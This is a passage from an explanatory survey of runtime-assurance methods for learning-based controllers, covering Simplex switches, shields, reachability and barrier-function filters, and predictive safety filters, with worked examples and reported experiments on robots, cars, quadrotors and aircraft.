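| Controller | Largest deviation from path (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Poorly trained controller alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Simplex with the learned controller | 0.708 | 0.492 |
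| Simplex with the poorly trained controller | 0.936 | 0.500 |
| Regulated Pure Pursuit, a standard conventional controller | 0.734 | 0.949 |

Simplex kept both learned controllers within the one-metre limit, but the robot was then hardly faster than with the fallback alone. A conventional controller went almost twice as fast and also stayed within the limit. On a gently curving track, the protected controller averaged 0.543 metres per second, the fallback 0.498 and the conventional controller 0.995. Hobbs and colleagues' advice to use a simple controller on its own where it is good enough would apply to this job.

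The largest deviation under Simplex, 0.936 metres, was also well above the 0.681 metres predicted in simulation. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp turns on the square track that the random paths did not cover. The region was wrong for this track, but the robot stayed within its limit because the designers had left a generous margin. The researchers also ran the poorly trained version with its fallback on a real robot but report no measurements from that run.

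### Weighing safety against speed

Each of these switches treats safety as a fixed requirement and lets performance suffer if necessary. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, give each controller a score that combines the two:

score = α₁ × performance − α₂ × collision likelihood

Performance here means average speed. A neural network estimates both quantities from the road, weather, traffic and state of the cameras. The researchers trained it on 111,800 simulated drives with each controller. While the advanced controller is driving, the system switches if the other controller's current score is higher.

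Deciding when to return control takes more computation, but the system has time for it because the safety controller is already driving. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible futures and focuses on the promising ones. For each decision, it simulates 500 futures with changing weather, traffic and camera faults, and subtracts points for frequent switching. It does not return control at junctions or roundabouts or during lane changes.

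In a driving simulator, Luo and colleagues compared Dynamic Simplex with each of its two controllers alone, running each 30 times on each of four tracks. The advanced controller, a neural network that steers by camera, never finished the first track, and the safety controller, the simulator's own autopilot, never finished the second. Dynamic Simplex finished all but one of its 120 runs. On the fourth track, its median time was 106 seconds, compared with 186 for the autopilot and 85 for the neural network. When the researchers permanently blocked the centre camera, Dynamic Simplex failed six of 120 runs, all on the second track. A version that judged both switches by the immediate score failed 33.

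These are good results for a system that chooses between two imperfect drivers, but they come with no Simplex guarantee. An autopilot that fails every run on a track has no known recoverable region there. The formula also allows a large enough gain in speed to outweigh a greater risk of collision. Luo and colleagues say that a real system would need a separate verification method to force a switch when necessary. Their design allows for one, but their experiments used only the learned estimates.

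### Several controllers in one robot

A robot usually has several layers of control, like the drones in Barron's Air Force project. Protecting the whole stack with a single switch makes the baseline controller and its region hard to verify. If each of *n* controllers has its own fallback, a central switch has to consider 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations.

SOTER lets programmers protect each controller separately, as long as no two protected modules write to the same output. The drone had one module for planning a route, one for following it and one for landing before the battery ran out. If each module satisfies its own safety rule, the whole system satisfies all of them.

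A controller can sometimes keep its rule only if another controller helps. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) address this by writing a contract for each component, as Barron's engineers did, and adding a formal proof rule. If one component guarantees *q* as long as *p* holds, and another always guarantees *p*, then the two together guarantee *q*.

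Their example is a simulated rover that must visit a series of targets without running out of power. It has no map, so the only route it knows to a charging station is the way it came. The mission planner must send it back when

*B* ≤ 2*E*<sub>step</sub> + *E*<sub>turn</sub> + (1 + ε)*E*<sub>out</sub>

where *B* is the charge left in the battery, *E*<sub>step</sub> is the most energy the rover can use before the next check, *E*<sub>turn</sub> is the energy needed to turn round, and *E*<sub>out</sub> is the energy used since the last charging station. The first term counts *E*<sub>step</sub> twice because the rover would have to retrace that stretch as well. The allowance ε covers any extra energy used on the way back.

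The planner can rely on this formula only if the navigation software retraces the route efficiently. The ordinary navigation controller does not guarantee that, but the navigation fallback does. So when the planner switches to its own fallback, the navigation software must switch to its fallback too. Feiler and Li had proposed a similar remedy for their linked pendulums, whose separate fallbacks could pull against each other.

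In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 of its 100 units of charge and reached the station with 0.07 left. The researchers had set ε to zero because they assumed the rover would retrace its path perfectly. On a real floor, a little wheel slip could have used up the last 0.07 units.

### An unverified baseline controller

For many plants, nobody can verify a baseline controller that is good enough to be useful. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes the need to verify the baseline controller. Its decision module checks each recovery plan just before it might be needed, so it does not matter how the baseline controller produced the plan.

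Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller adds further commands, making a sequence that should bring the plant to lasting safety.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe for ever, the module stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, the old sequence stays.
4. The plant carries out the first command in the stored sequence, and the module deletes that command. If only one command is left, the module keeps repeating it.

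If the module accepts a new sequence, the plant executes its first command, which comes from the advanced controller. If the module rejects the sequence, the plant follows the plan from an earlier cycle. The advanced controller can regain control as soon as the next cycle.

The safety proof requires only that, at every step, the stored sequence would keep the plant safe indefinitely from its current state. Engineers must supply a first sequence that meets this condition, and the module then replaces it only with another safe sequence. Executing the first command moves the plant to the second state on a path the module has already checked, so the remaining commands are still safe from there. Neither controller has to be correct, because if both output nonsense in the same cycle, the plant continues with the stored sequence.

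If the decision module cannot finish checking a new sequence in time, it abandons the check and uses the stored one. The trusted parts are the decision module, the model of the plant and the first sequence. Engineers also have to keep faults in the two controllers from reaching the module, for example by running the controllers on separate hardware.

### The end of a stored sequence

The sequence must end in what Hobbs and colleagues call a backup set, here a state from which repeating the last command is always safe. For robots or aircraft that keep moving, showing this takes a geometric argument. Suppose two of them keep constant velocities. If *d* is their relative position and *w* their relative velocity, the square of the distance between them after time *t* is

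|*d*|² + 2(*d* · *w*)*t* + |*w*|²*t*²

If *d* · *w* is zero or positive, the distance can never shrink, so a pair that is moving apart will keep moving apart.

For their robots, Mehmood and colleagues used a different test, which requires that the lines along which any two robots are heading do not cross. As stated, this test is not strict enough. Two robots heading towards each other along parallel lines one unit apart would satisfy the test, but the safety rule requires a separation of 1.7 units. Checking *d* · *w* would rule out such an encounter, which was unlikely in the experiment because the baseline controller sent all the robots outwards from the centre of a circle.

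### Robots and F-16s on a circle

In the robot experiment, the simulated robots started around a circle and had to reach the opposite side. Both controllers used *model predictive control*, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan the next few seconds. The researchers limited the optimisation time so that the controllers would make mistakes. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected the proposed sequence ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

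The module could also allow for sensor errors or disturbances by computing every state that the robots could reach. For seven robots, this took a laptop about 1.5 milliseconds with sensor errors and 2 milliseconds with disturbances, out of a 300-millisecond control cycle.

The second experiment used a detailed simulation of F-16s, again flying across a circle. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The networks output turning advice for one aircraft to avoid one other. In larger groups, the researchers had each aircraft follow the advice about its nearest neighbour. A sequence could end only when every aircraft was flying nearly level and every pair had been moving apart for several seconds.

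| Number of aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft the required 1,500 feet apart every time. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made the aircraft swerve much more than necessary. With 15, the aircraft circled the centre as if it were a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

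The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. Simulating 30 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about eight seconds, four times the interval between commands. With a processor for each aircraft, it would take just over half a second. A slow check would not cause a collision, but the advanced controller would rarely be used. In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, Mehmood, Bak and colleagues describe the design's main trade-off as no longer having to prove that the baseline controller is safe, but needing a more complicated decision module that runs quickly enough.

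### A fallback that grows to fit the controller

Neural Simplex trains the network to stay inside the recoverable region. Maderbacher and colleagues instead enlarge the region to suit the advanced controller, either by proving that more states are recoverable or by adding patches to the baseline controller.

One example is a plant with one variable, which must stay between −3 and 8. The first analysis proves the baseline controller safe between −1 and 2. The advanced controller, which is meant to keep the value high, proposes a command that would lead to 4. A new proof shows that the baseline controller can also recover from 4, so the safe region grows to include it. From 6, however, the baseline controller would keep raising the value past the limit. The system finds a patch, two "down" commands in a row, that returns the value to 4. Another repair extends the safe region to 8, the highest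 value allowed.

The researchers also simulated a racing car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. Computing the first region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. During the race, checking a command took about 10 milliseconds, and proving new states recoverable took less than a second. If a proof takes too long for the control cycle, the baseline controller can drive while the computer finishes it, so the result is ready for the next lap. The first lap needed many proofs, and later laps needed about 40 each.

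The system tries to prove a whole box of nearby states safe at once, rather than one state at a time. With small boxes, it enlarged the region 2,945 times in seven and a half laps, and the baseline controller had to act 123 times. Making the boxes four times as wide cut the enlargements to 803, but the proofs failed more often, so the baseline controller acted 268 times.

Patching was much slower. Simulating ten laps with patching took four hours for Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone, so the researchers recommend patching in a simulator before the car is used. The experiment also did not test a learned controller, although the method makes no assumptions about the advanced controller. A conventional path-following program drove a simulated car that, unlike a real one, could change speed instantly.

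### When the learned part is the camera

All these switches require the plant's current state. Desai and colleagues explicitly trust the software that estimates the drone's position, and Phan and colleagues assume that both of their controllers receive the plant's full state. If a neural network supplies that information, an error can give the controller, the fallback and the switch wrong input at the same time.

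Engineers at Collins Aerospace faced this problem with an aircraft that steers itself along taxiways and runways. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes their design, in which a neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and conventional software steers. The architecture follows the first edition of ASTM F3269, with the network as the complex function.

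Three monitors estimate the same distance without using the network. One uses satellite navigation, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third adds up the aircraft's measured accelerations. The system uses the estimate with the highest confidence, normally the satellite one. It then predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked, and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt.

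Slowing down is useful because stopping on a runway is itself hazardous. At a lower speed, the aircraft needs less room to stop, and the network and monitors have more time to improve their estimates. A separate monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. If they do, the aircraft can return to normal speed.

Collins Aerospace tested the system on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, using networks that its engineers had deliberately trained badly. One network was trained only on morning images and steered the aircraft at four in the afternoon, when the light was different. Another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no figures for how often the monitors missed an error or stopped the aircraft unnecessarily.

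Cofer also asks whether engineers can make the monitors and the fallback easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case, because other instruments can measure the same distance and the aircraft can stop. A network that recognises pedestrians would be much harder to check, because no satellite receiver can show where they are.

### What each design has to verify

| Design | What must be verified | What may be a black box | Does control return? |
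|---|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | Baseline controller, recoverable region and switch | Advanced controller | After a person re-enables the advanced controller |
| Neural Simplex | Same as the original | Neural network, before and after retraining | Yes, if no new switch is likely soon |
| SOTER | Baseline controller, both sets of states and timing | Advanced controller, if its possible commands are known | Yes, once the robot is in the *safer* set |
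| 2025 path tracking | Fallback and its region, which the researchers only tested by simulation | Learned controller | Yes, after at least 12.45 seconds |
| Dynamic Simplex | Safety controller and a separate check that forces a switch, neither of which the experiments had | Advanced controller | Yes, if simulated futures favour it |
| Component-based Simplex | Every fallback and switch, and the contracts between components | Advanced controllers | Yes, for example after recharging |
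| Black-Box Simplex | Decision module, plant model and first stored sequence | Both controllers | Yes, as soon as a new sequence passes |
| 2025 Graz design | First baseline controller and region, then every extension and patch | Advanced controller | Yes, whenever its command passes |
| Collins taxiing system | Monitors, the software that chooses between them, and the slow and halt responses | Camera network | Yes, when the monitors allow normal speed |

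## How do shields and safety filters correct a learning agent's actions?

A Simplex switch hands control to a baseline controller, which is more intervention than needed when a learning agent's command is only slightly unsafe. Researchers have therefore built filters that act on individual commands, either by removing unsafe actions from the agent's options or by replacing an unsafe command with a safe one close to it.

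The four kinds of filter in common use are shields, reachability filters, control barrier function filters and predictive safety filters. They don't depend on how the agent works, so they can guard an agent that changes as it learns, but they all require some model of the plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls this unavoidable, because an action's safety depends on the state, and without a model there is no way to know which actions to allow.

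### Shields: solving a game in advance

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot water tank as an example to explain shields. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to save energy. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn it. The safety rules are known, however. The 100-litre tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

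Engineers first write these rules in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second. Part of the tank's specification is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The last part requires a valve that closes at one step to stay closed for the next two. Constraints on water levels alone could not express this rule, because it depends on what the valve did earlier. The shield therefore keeps a small memory of recent events.

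The engineers also write an *abstraction*, a simplified model of everything the plant might do. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The abstraction leaves out the heater because the safety rules don't depend on it.

A computer then combines the rules and the abstraction into a two-player game. At each turn, the environment chooses any water level that the abstraction allows, and the controller chooses an action. The controller loses if a rule is ever broken. For the tank, this game has 602 states. The computer first crosses out the states in which a rule is already broken. It then crosses out every state from which the environment could force the game into a crossed-out state, and repeats this step until no such states remain. The states that are left form the *winning region*, which is the discrete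 counterpart of the largest possible safe set.

The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to another winning state. For the tank, this means the agent may not open the valve above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flowed out. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

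Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The agent can also rank several actions, in which case the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

The shield has two proven properties, correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that the plant never breaks a rule and the agent always has at least one action available. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some plant consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. Both properties are relative to the abstraction. For example, the shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds 94 litres, even if water is being drawn off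 and the level is falling. If the plant does something that the abstraction rules out, the safety game used to construct the shield counts as won for the controller, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

In the main driving test, a simulated car had to learn to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. A desktop computer built the shield in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

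Such short computing times depend on a small abstraction, because the number of states multiplies with each added interacting part. Two water tanks fed by one pipe could need a game with 602² states, or about 362,000. Running the finished shield takes little computation because it only looks up the current state.

The shield also needs accurate inputs. In a test on the video game *Seaquest*, the agent learned from the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and passengers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable instruments to measure each of these.

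Later work has made the method more flexible. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) shows how to derive a correct shield from any winning strategy for the game. The usual shield uses the strategy that permits the most actions, but a designer can now choose a stricter one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with plants that behave randomly and whose probabilities are uncertain. It requires the chance of a violation to be no greater than some limit *p*. The shield uses an upper bound on that chance for each abstract state, and the bound at the start must not exceed *p*. The paper proves that the shield always leaves the agent at least one allowed action and that every agent that obeys the shield meets the limit, even if the uncertain probabilities take their worst values. The method still needs someone to supply a finite abstraction.

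### Reachability filters: acting at the boundary

A flying robot's height and speed vary continuously, and its engineers may not know exactly how the air will push it. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) also treats safety as a game, but in continuous time. The controller tries to keep the plant inside its constraint set, while an imaginary opponent chooses the worst disturbance within stated limits.

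Let *l*(*x*) measure how far the state *x* is from breaking a rule, with negative values once the rule is broken. The *safety function* *V*(*x*) is the lowest value *l* ever reaches from *x* if both players do their best. The safe set contains every state where *V*(*x*) ≥ 0. For the car approaching a wall, *l* is the distance to the wall. With no disturbance, the closest the car must come to the wall is its distance after an emergency stop, so *V* is *h*/2 while the car moves forward, where *h* = −2*x* − *v*² as before.

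The filter then follows a simple rule:

- If *V*(*x*) > 0, the learning agent does whatever it likes.
- Otherwise, the filter applies the command that raises *V* fastest against the worst disturbance.

The computation that produces *V* also produces the best safe command for every state, so engineers don't need to design a baseline controller. They do need to know the plant's approximate equations and how large the disturbance could be. Suppose the car might be pushed forward by up to 0.2 metres per second squared. Full braking would then guarantee a deceleration of only 0.8, and a car moving at 3.5 metres per second would need 7.7 metres to stop instead of 6.1. A larger allowance makes the safe set smaller and gives the agent less room to explore, but if the allowance is too small, the guarantee may be false.

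The computer finds *V* by solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation on a grid of states, starting with *V* = *l* and working backwards in time until the values stop changing. As with simulating recoveries from a grid of starting states, each extra variable multiplies the work. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point to techniques for splitting a plant into loosely linked parts. At run time, the filter only has to look up stored values.

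In a test of the filter, a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, learned to follow a target height in a room 2.8 metres high. Another controller kept it steady sideways, so the filter dealt with just two variables, height and vertical speed. The quadrotor began in mid-air with all the learning agent's settings at zero, so the agent's first action was to switch off the thrust, and the quadrotor fell. The filter applied full thrust near the floor and stopped the fall. The quadrotor hovered there for a while as control switched rapidly between the filter and the agent. After about 40 seconds the agent got it to climb away, and after a minute it was roughly following its target. The quadrotor never crashed, although the target repeatedly dropped to 10 centimetres above the floor.

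For that flight, Fisac and colleagues fixed the disturbance allowance at 1.5 metres per second squared. They also let the system estimate the disturbance from flight data with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function and how uncertain the estimate is at each point. The system used the range that should contain the disturbance with 95% probability. After ten seconds of flight, it computed a new safe set in about two seconds, but the set was too large because it was based on very little data.

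The quadrotor still stayed safe because the filter also checked its own model. If recent measurements made the assumed range look unreliable at the current state, the filter took over even if *V* was positive. The researchers tested this check separately by switching on a fan that blew on the quadrotor, most strongly near the floor. The quadrotor hit the ground several times without the check, but when the check was on, it retreated from the disturbed air and stayed away. The version of the check that was fast enough for flight guarantees only that safety is unlikely to get worse at the current state. Fisac and colleagues also derived a stronger check that covers all future time, but it takes much more computation.

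Gaussian processes remain a common way to combine reachability with data. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) uses them to build safe sets whose guarantees hold with a stated probability.

### Control barrier functions: the nearest permitted command

A reachability filter leaves the agent alone until the plant reaches the boundary, then intervenes with full force. A *control barrier function* makes it possible to intervene earlier and more gently. The function *h* is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Instead of waiting for *h* to reach zero, the filter limits how fast it may fall:

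d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*h*

*h* may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as *h* approaches zero, so *h* never becomes negative.

For the car, *h* changes at the rate −2*v*(1 + *u*), where *u* is the commanded acceleration. Substituting this into the rule gives

*u* ≤ *h*/(2*v*) − 1

Full braking, *u* = −1, always satisfies this inside the safe set, so the filter can never run out of permitted commands.

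Suppose the agent commands full acceleration, *u* = 1, from 8 metres away at 3 metres per second. Here *h* is 7 and the limit is 7/6 − 1, or about 0.17, so the filter reduces the acceleration to 0.17. The Simplex switch in the earlier example would have let the full command through. At 6.375 metres and 3.5 metres per second, *h* is only 0.5 and the limit is about −0.93, so the filter brakes almost as hard as the switch, which applies full braking, −1.

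If the filter updates continuously and the agent never stops asking for full acceleration, the car moves as follows:

| Time (s) | Distance from wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Filtered command (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 3.00 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 5.07 | 2.75 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 2.08 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.25 | −0.86 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.39 | −0.84 |

After that, the car creeps towards the wall more and more slowly without touching it. With the switch, the same agent makes the car repeatedly touch the wall and back away.

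Engineers can delay the intervention by multiplying *h* in the rule by a constant *c* greater than 1. The limit becomes *ch*/(2*v*) − 1, and the filter reduces full acceleration when an emergency stop would leave less than 2*v*/*c* metres to spare.

| Constant *c* | Room to spare when trimming starts at 3 m/s | Command allowed at 8 m and 3 m/s | Command allowed at 6.375 m and 3.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
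| 1 | 6 m | 0.17 | −0.93 |
| 2 | 3 m | 1 | −0.86 |
| 10 | 0.6 m | 1 | −0.29 |

A larger constant gives the agent more freedom but requires the filter to update more often. If the filter holds each command for half a second, a constant of 10 is unsafe. A car 6.375 metres from the wall that brakes at only 0.29 metres per second squared for that long would end up 4.66 metres from the wall, still moving at 3.36 metres per second. It would then need 5.64 metres to stop.

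Most plants have several commands and several rules, so the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step. Hobbs and colleagues write it as

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖² subject to *a*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)*u* + *b*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) ≥ 0 for every rule *i*

where *u*<sub>des</sub> is the command the agent wanted and *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> come from the plant's equations. For the car, *a* is −2*v* and *b* is *h* − 2*v*. The rules are linear in *u* as long as the command enters the plant's equations linearly, as it does for many machines. The problem is then a *quadratic program*, which computers solve quickly.

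The filter guarantees safety if obeying the rules keeps the plant inside the safe set and if, from every state in that set, at least one command within the actuators' limits obeys all the rules. The filter can use any available command, so the set need not be one that a particular baseline controller can keep the plant in. Finding a suitable *h* is the hard part, and for complicated plants it is as difficult as finding the recoverable region for a Simplex switch.

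Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combined such a filter with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Their rule applies to one step at a time:

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − η) *h*(present state)

where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 0, *h* may never fall. At η = 1, the next state only has to lie in the safe set, which is the same test a Simplex switch uses, but the filter responds to a failure with the nearest permitted command.

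The first test was a simulated inverted pendulum that had to stay within one radian (57 degrees) of upright. The filter's model of the pendulum had the mass and the length wrong by 40%. A Gaussian process estimated the resulting errors from data, and the filter allowed for the remaining uncertainty, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, not with certainty. The pendulum never left its limits during training with the filter, but it went far outside them when the same algorithms ran without it. By the end of training, the filter no longer had to intervene.

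This was a fairly easy problem for a filter, because the limit applied only to the pendulum's angle. An angle limit was enough because the motor, at the edge of the permitted range, could accelerate the pendulum more than three times as hard as gravity did. With a weaker motor, the safe set would have had to depend on speed too, as the car's does.

The second test simulated five cars in a line, with the agent driving the fourth. The filter had to keep at least 2 metres between cars, using a crude model of the agent's car and an inaccurate model of the drivers in front and behind. With the filter, the cars never came closer than that, even though one of the two learning algorithms never learned to drive well. Without it, almost every trial had a collision, even late in training.

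Sometimes no command satisfies the safety constraints, for example because the actuators are too weak. In such cases, Cheng and colleagues let the filter violate the constraints by the smallest possible amount, and the optimisation penalises any violation heavily. The plant may then leave the safe set slightly, but the filter still has a command to apply. The computation time for the Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of data points, so Cheng and colleagues kept only about the latest 1,000.

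The biggest assumption these filters make is that somebody supplies a valid safe set, and several newer designs try to learn one. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) learns a function of both the state and the command, so the filter can check a command without a separate model to predict its effect. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the barrier function *h* on examples that a safety sensor labelled safe or unsafe. The training penalises *h* for being too low on safe examples or too high on unsafe ones.

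The 2026 paper also derives limits on the probability that the plant leaves the safe set. These limits apply to the real plant only if the learned safe set lies entirely inside the true one. Getting every example right doesn't establish this, since an unsafe state may lie between two safe examples. Engineers therefore still have to verify a learned *h*, even though they don't have to derive it.

### Predictive safety filters: finding a way back

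Predictive safety filters avoid computing a large safe set in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, start with a small set of states known to be safe for ever, such as a pendulum hanging almost straight down. At each step, the filter looks for a plan that begins as closely as possible to the agent's command and ends in that set:

minimise ‖*u*<sub>L</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub>‖ subject to *x*<sub>i+1</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *u*<sub>i</sub>), every *x*<sub>i</sub> and *u*<sub>i</sub> within its limits, and *x*<sub>N</sub> in the terminal safe set

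Here *u*<sub>L</sub> is the agent's command, *u*<sub>0</sub> is the first command in the plan, *f* is the model of the plant, and *N* is the number of steps. If the agent's command is safe, the filter finds a plan that starts with that command and passes the command to the plant. If not, the filter applies the nearest first command from which a safe plan exists.

When the filter can't find a new plan of the full length, it looks for one that is a step shorter, which must exist because the rest of the previous plan still leads to the terminal set. It keeps shortening the plan as long as necessary. If the plant reaches the terminal set without a new plan, a simple controller takes over there. Black-Box Simplex similarly relies on a stored sequence, but a baseline controller proposes each recovery, whereas a predictive filter searches for one itself.

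When the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, the filter needs to plan eight half-second steps ahead, one of full acceleration and seven of braking. This plan stops the car before the wall, so the filter accepts full acceleration. At 6.375 metres and 3.5 metres per second, full acceleration would make it impossible to stop in time. The nearest first command that still lets the car stop is −0.85.

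The model behind these plans can be wrong, so Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits on later steps, where errors have had more time to build up. In their experiment, the limits were about 20% tighter at the tenth step of a plan and 38% tighter at the twentieth and last. The filter also keeps its plans within regions where the model's predictions are reasonably certain. As the agent collects data, those regions grow and the filter lets the agent go further.

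The experiment used a simulated pendulum that started out hanging down. The agent had to learn to swing it upright, to 180 degrees, without going past 185. The terminal set contained states in which the pendulum was within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and moving at no more than 30 degrees per second. The agent started with a little data from near the bottom, and the filter planned 20 steps ahead. After eight attempts totaling 30 seconds, the agent had swung the pendulum upright without breaking a limit. Without the filter, it broke the limits. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

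Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the plant stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability, if the first plan exists and the model's errors are small enough. They show that a small enough error bound exists for any amount of tightening, but they don't give its size. For the pendulum, they based the amount of tightening on many random simulations.

The method's other weakness is the amount of computation it needs. The filter has to solve a nonlinear optimisation problem within every control cycle, which is much harder than solving a quadratic program. It was fast enough for a pendulum with two state variables. The method can handle more variables than a reachability filter because it does not need a grid covering every possible state.

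Small errors in the model can also leave the plant in a state where the filter cannot find a plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, added a second optimisation problem that always has a solution, because it penalises plans that break limits instead of ruling them out. Solving it repeatedly brings the plant back towards states where the original filter works. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) applies predictive filters to plants modelled by neural networks that also estimate their own uncertainty.

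### Is the smallest correction the best one?

In the car example, the filters respond differently to an agent that commands full acceleration. In this comparison the switch, the shield and the predictive filter act every half second, and the other two act continuously. The shield lets the agent choose between accelerating, holding speed and braking, and its abstraction is exact.

| Filter | Command applied at 8 m and 3 m/s | Command applied at 6.375 m and 3.5 m/s |
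|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | 1 | −1 |
| Shield with three actions | 1 | −1, the only safe action left |
| Reachability filter | 1 | 1 for another 0.04 seconds, then −1 |
| Barrier function filter, *c* = 1 | 0.17 | −0.93 |
| Predictive safety filter | 1 | −0.85 |

The barrier function filter makes smaller corrections, but sooner. It changes the agent's action at 8 metres, where no other filter does. A "minimal" correction is the smallest change that satisfies the filter's own rule, so a cautious rule can still require many corrections. Barrier functions give smoother commands than a switch does, but Hobbs and colleagues note that these functions need more computation and make the filter more complicated.

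Fisac and colleagues chose the strongest recovery command over the nearest permitted one. At the boundary of the safe set, the nearest permitted command may only keep the plant on the boundary, while the strongest recovery moves it inwards and leaves some room for error in the model.

The experiments show drawbacks to both small corrections and strong recoveries. Early in training, Cheng and colleagues' filter held the pendulum close to its limit, where an error larger than the filter allowed for could have pushed it past that limit. The quadrotor's stronger recoveries kept it off the floor but caused rapid switching near the boundary, which smooth filters avoid. Engineers who trust their model can use small corrections, which interfere less with the agent's actions. Those who don't can use the strongest recovery, or choose a smaller constant in the barrier rule so that the filter starts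 correcting further from the boundary.

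## Did shields and safety filters descend from Simplex?

Some learning systems inherited their safety switch directly from Simplex, but shields and the other common filters seem to have different origins. Simplex came first, and all these designs put a trusted check between a controller and a plant, so readers can easily mistake the resemblance for descent. A filter's inventors may have taken the design from Simplex or reached the same structure independently. Later writers may also have grouped the designs together because they work alike, whatever their history.

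### What the reference lists show

The 2017 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues that brought shields to reinforcement learning has 24 references. None is by Sha or Seto, and none is about Simplex or run-time assurance. The same is true of the 41 references in Fisac and colleagues' 2017 paper on reachability filters.

Alshiekh and colleagues write that they adopted the idea of shields from Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, who proposed it in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). Simplex is not among that paper's 20 references either.

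A missing citation is limited evidence that researchers were not influenced by Simplex, because they can know a design and leave it out, or pick up an idea from a colleague without learning where it began. A citation can also mean little. Of the four works that Hobbs and colleagues cite as sources on Simplex designs, one is an article about the security of Google's Chrome browser. Researchers give better evidence when they state where they got an idea, as Alshiekh and colleagues do, or explain which older methods they tried to improve.

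### Shields came from logic and program monitoring

Bloem and colleagues wanted to protect digital circuits that are too complex to verify or that contain parts from suppliers who do not release the source code. They proposed attaching a shield, a small, automatically generated component that corrects the circuit's output whenever it breaks a critical rule. Engineers could then certify the shield, or the program that generates it, instead of the whole circuit. Their reasoning is very close to Sha's about complex software, but it starts from a different technical literature.

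One part of that literature is runtime enforcement, which makes a running program obey a policy. Fred Schneider's method stops the program when it is about to break the policy. The method of Jay Ligatti and colleagues suppresses or inserts individual actions, and that of Yliès Falcone and colleagues holds actions back until they are known to be safe. None of these methods suits a circuit that must produce an output at every clock tick, because such a circuit cannot stop, skip a step or wait to see what happens next.

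The other part is reactive synthesis, which builds a system automatically from a logical description of what it should do. Alonzo Church posed this problem in the early 1960s, and later researchers solved versions of it by treating them as games between the system and its environment. The description normally has to be complete, and writing it can be as hard as designing the system. Bloem and colleagues avoided the need for a complete description by describing only a few critical rules and leaving everything else to the existing circuit.

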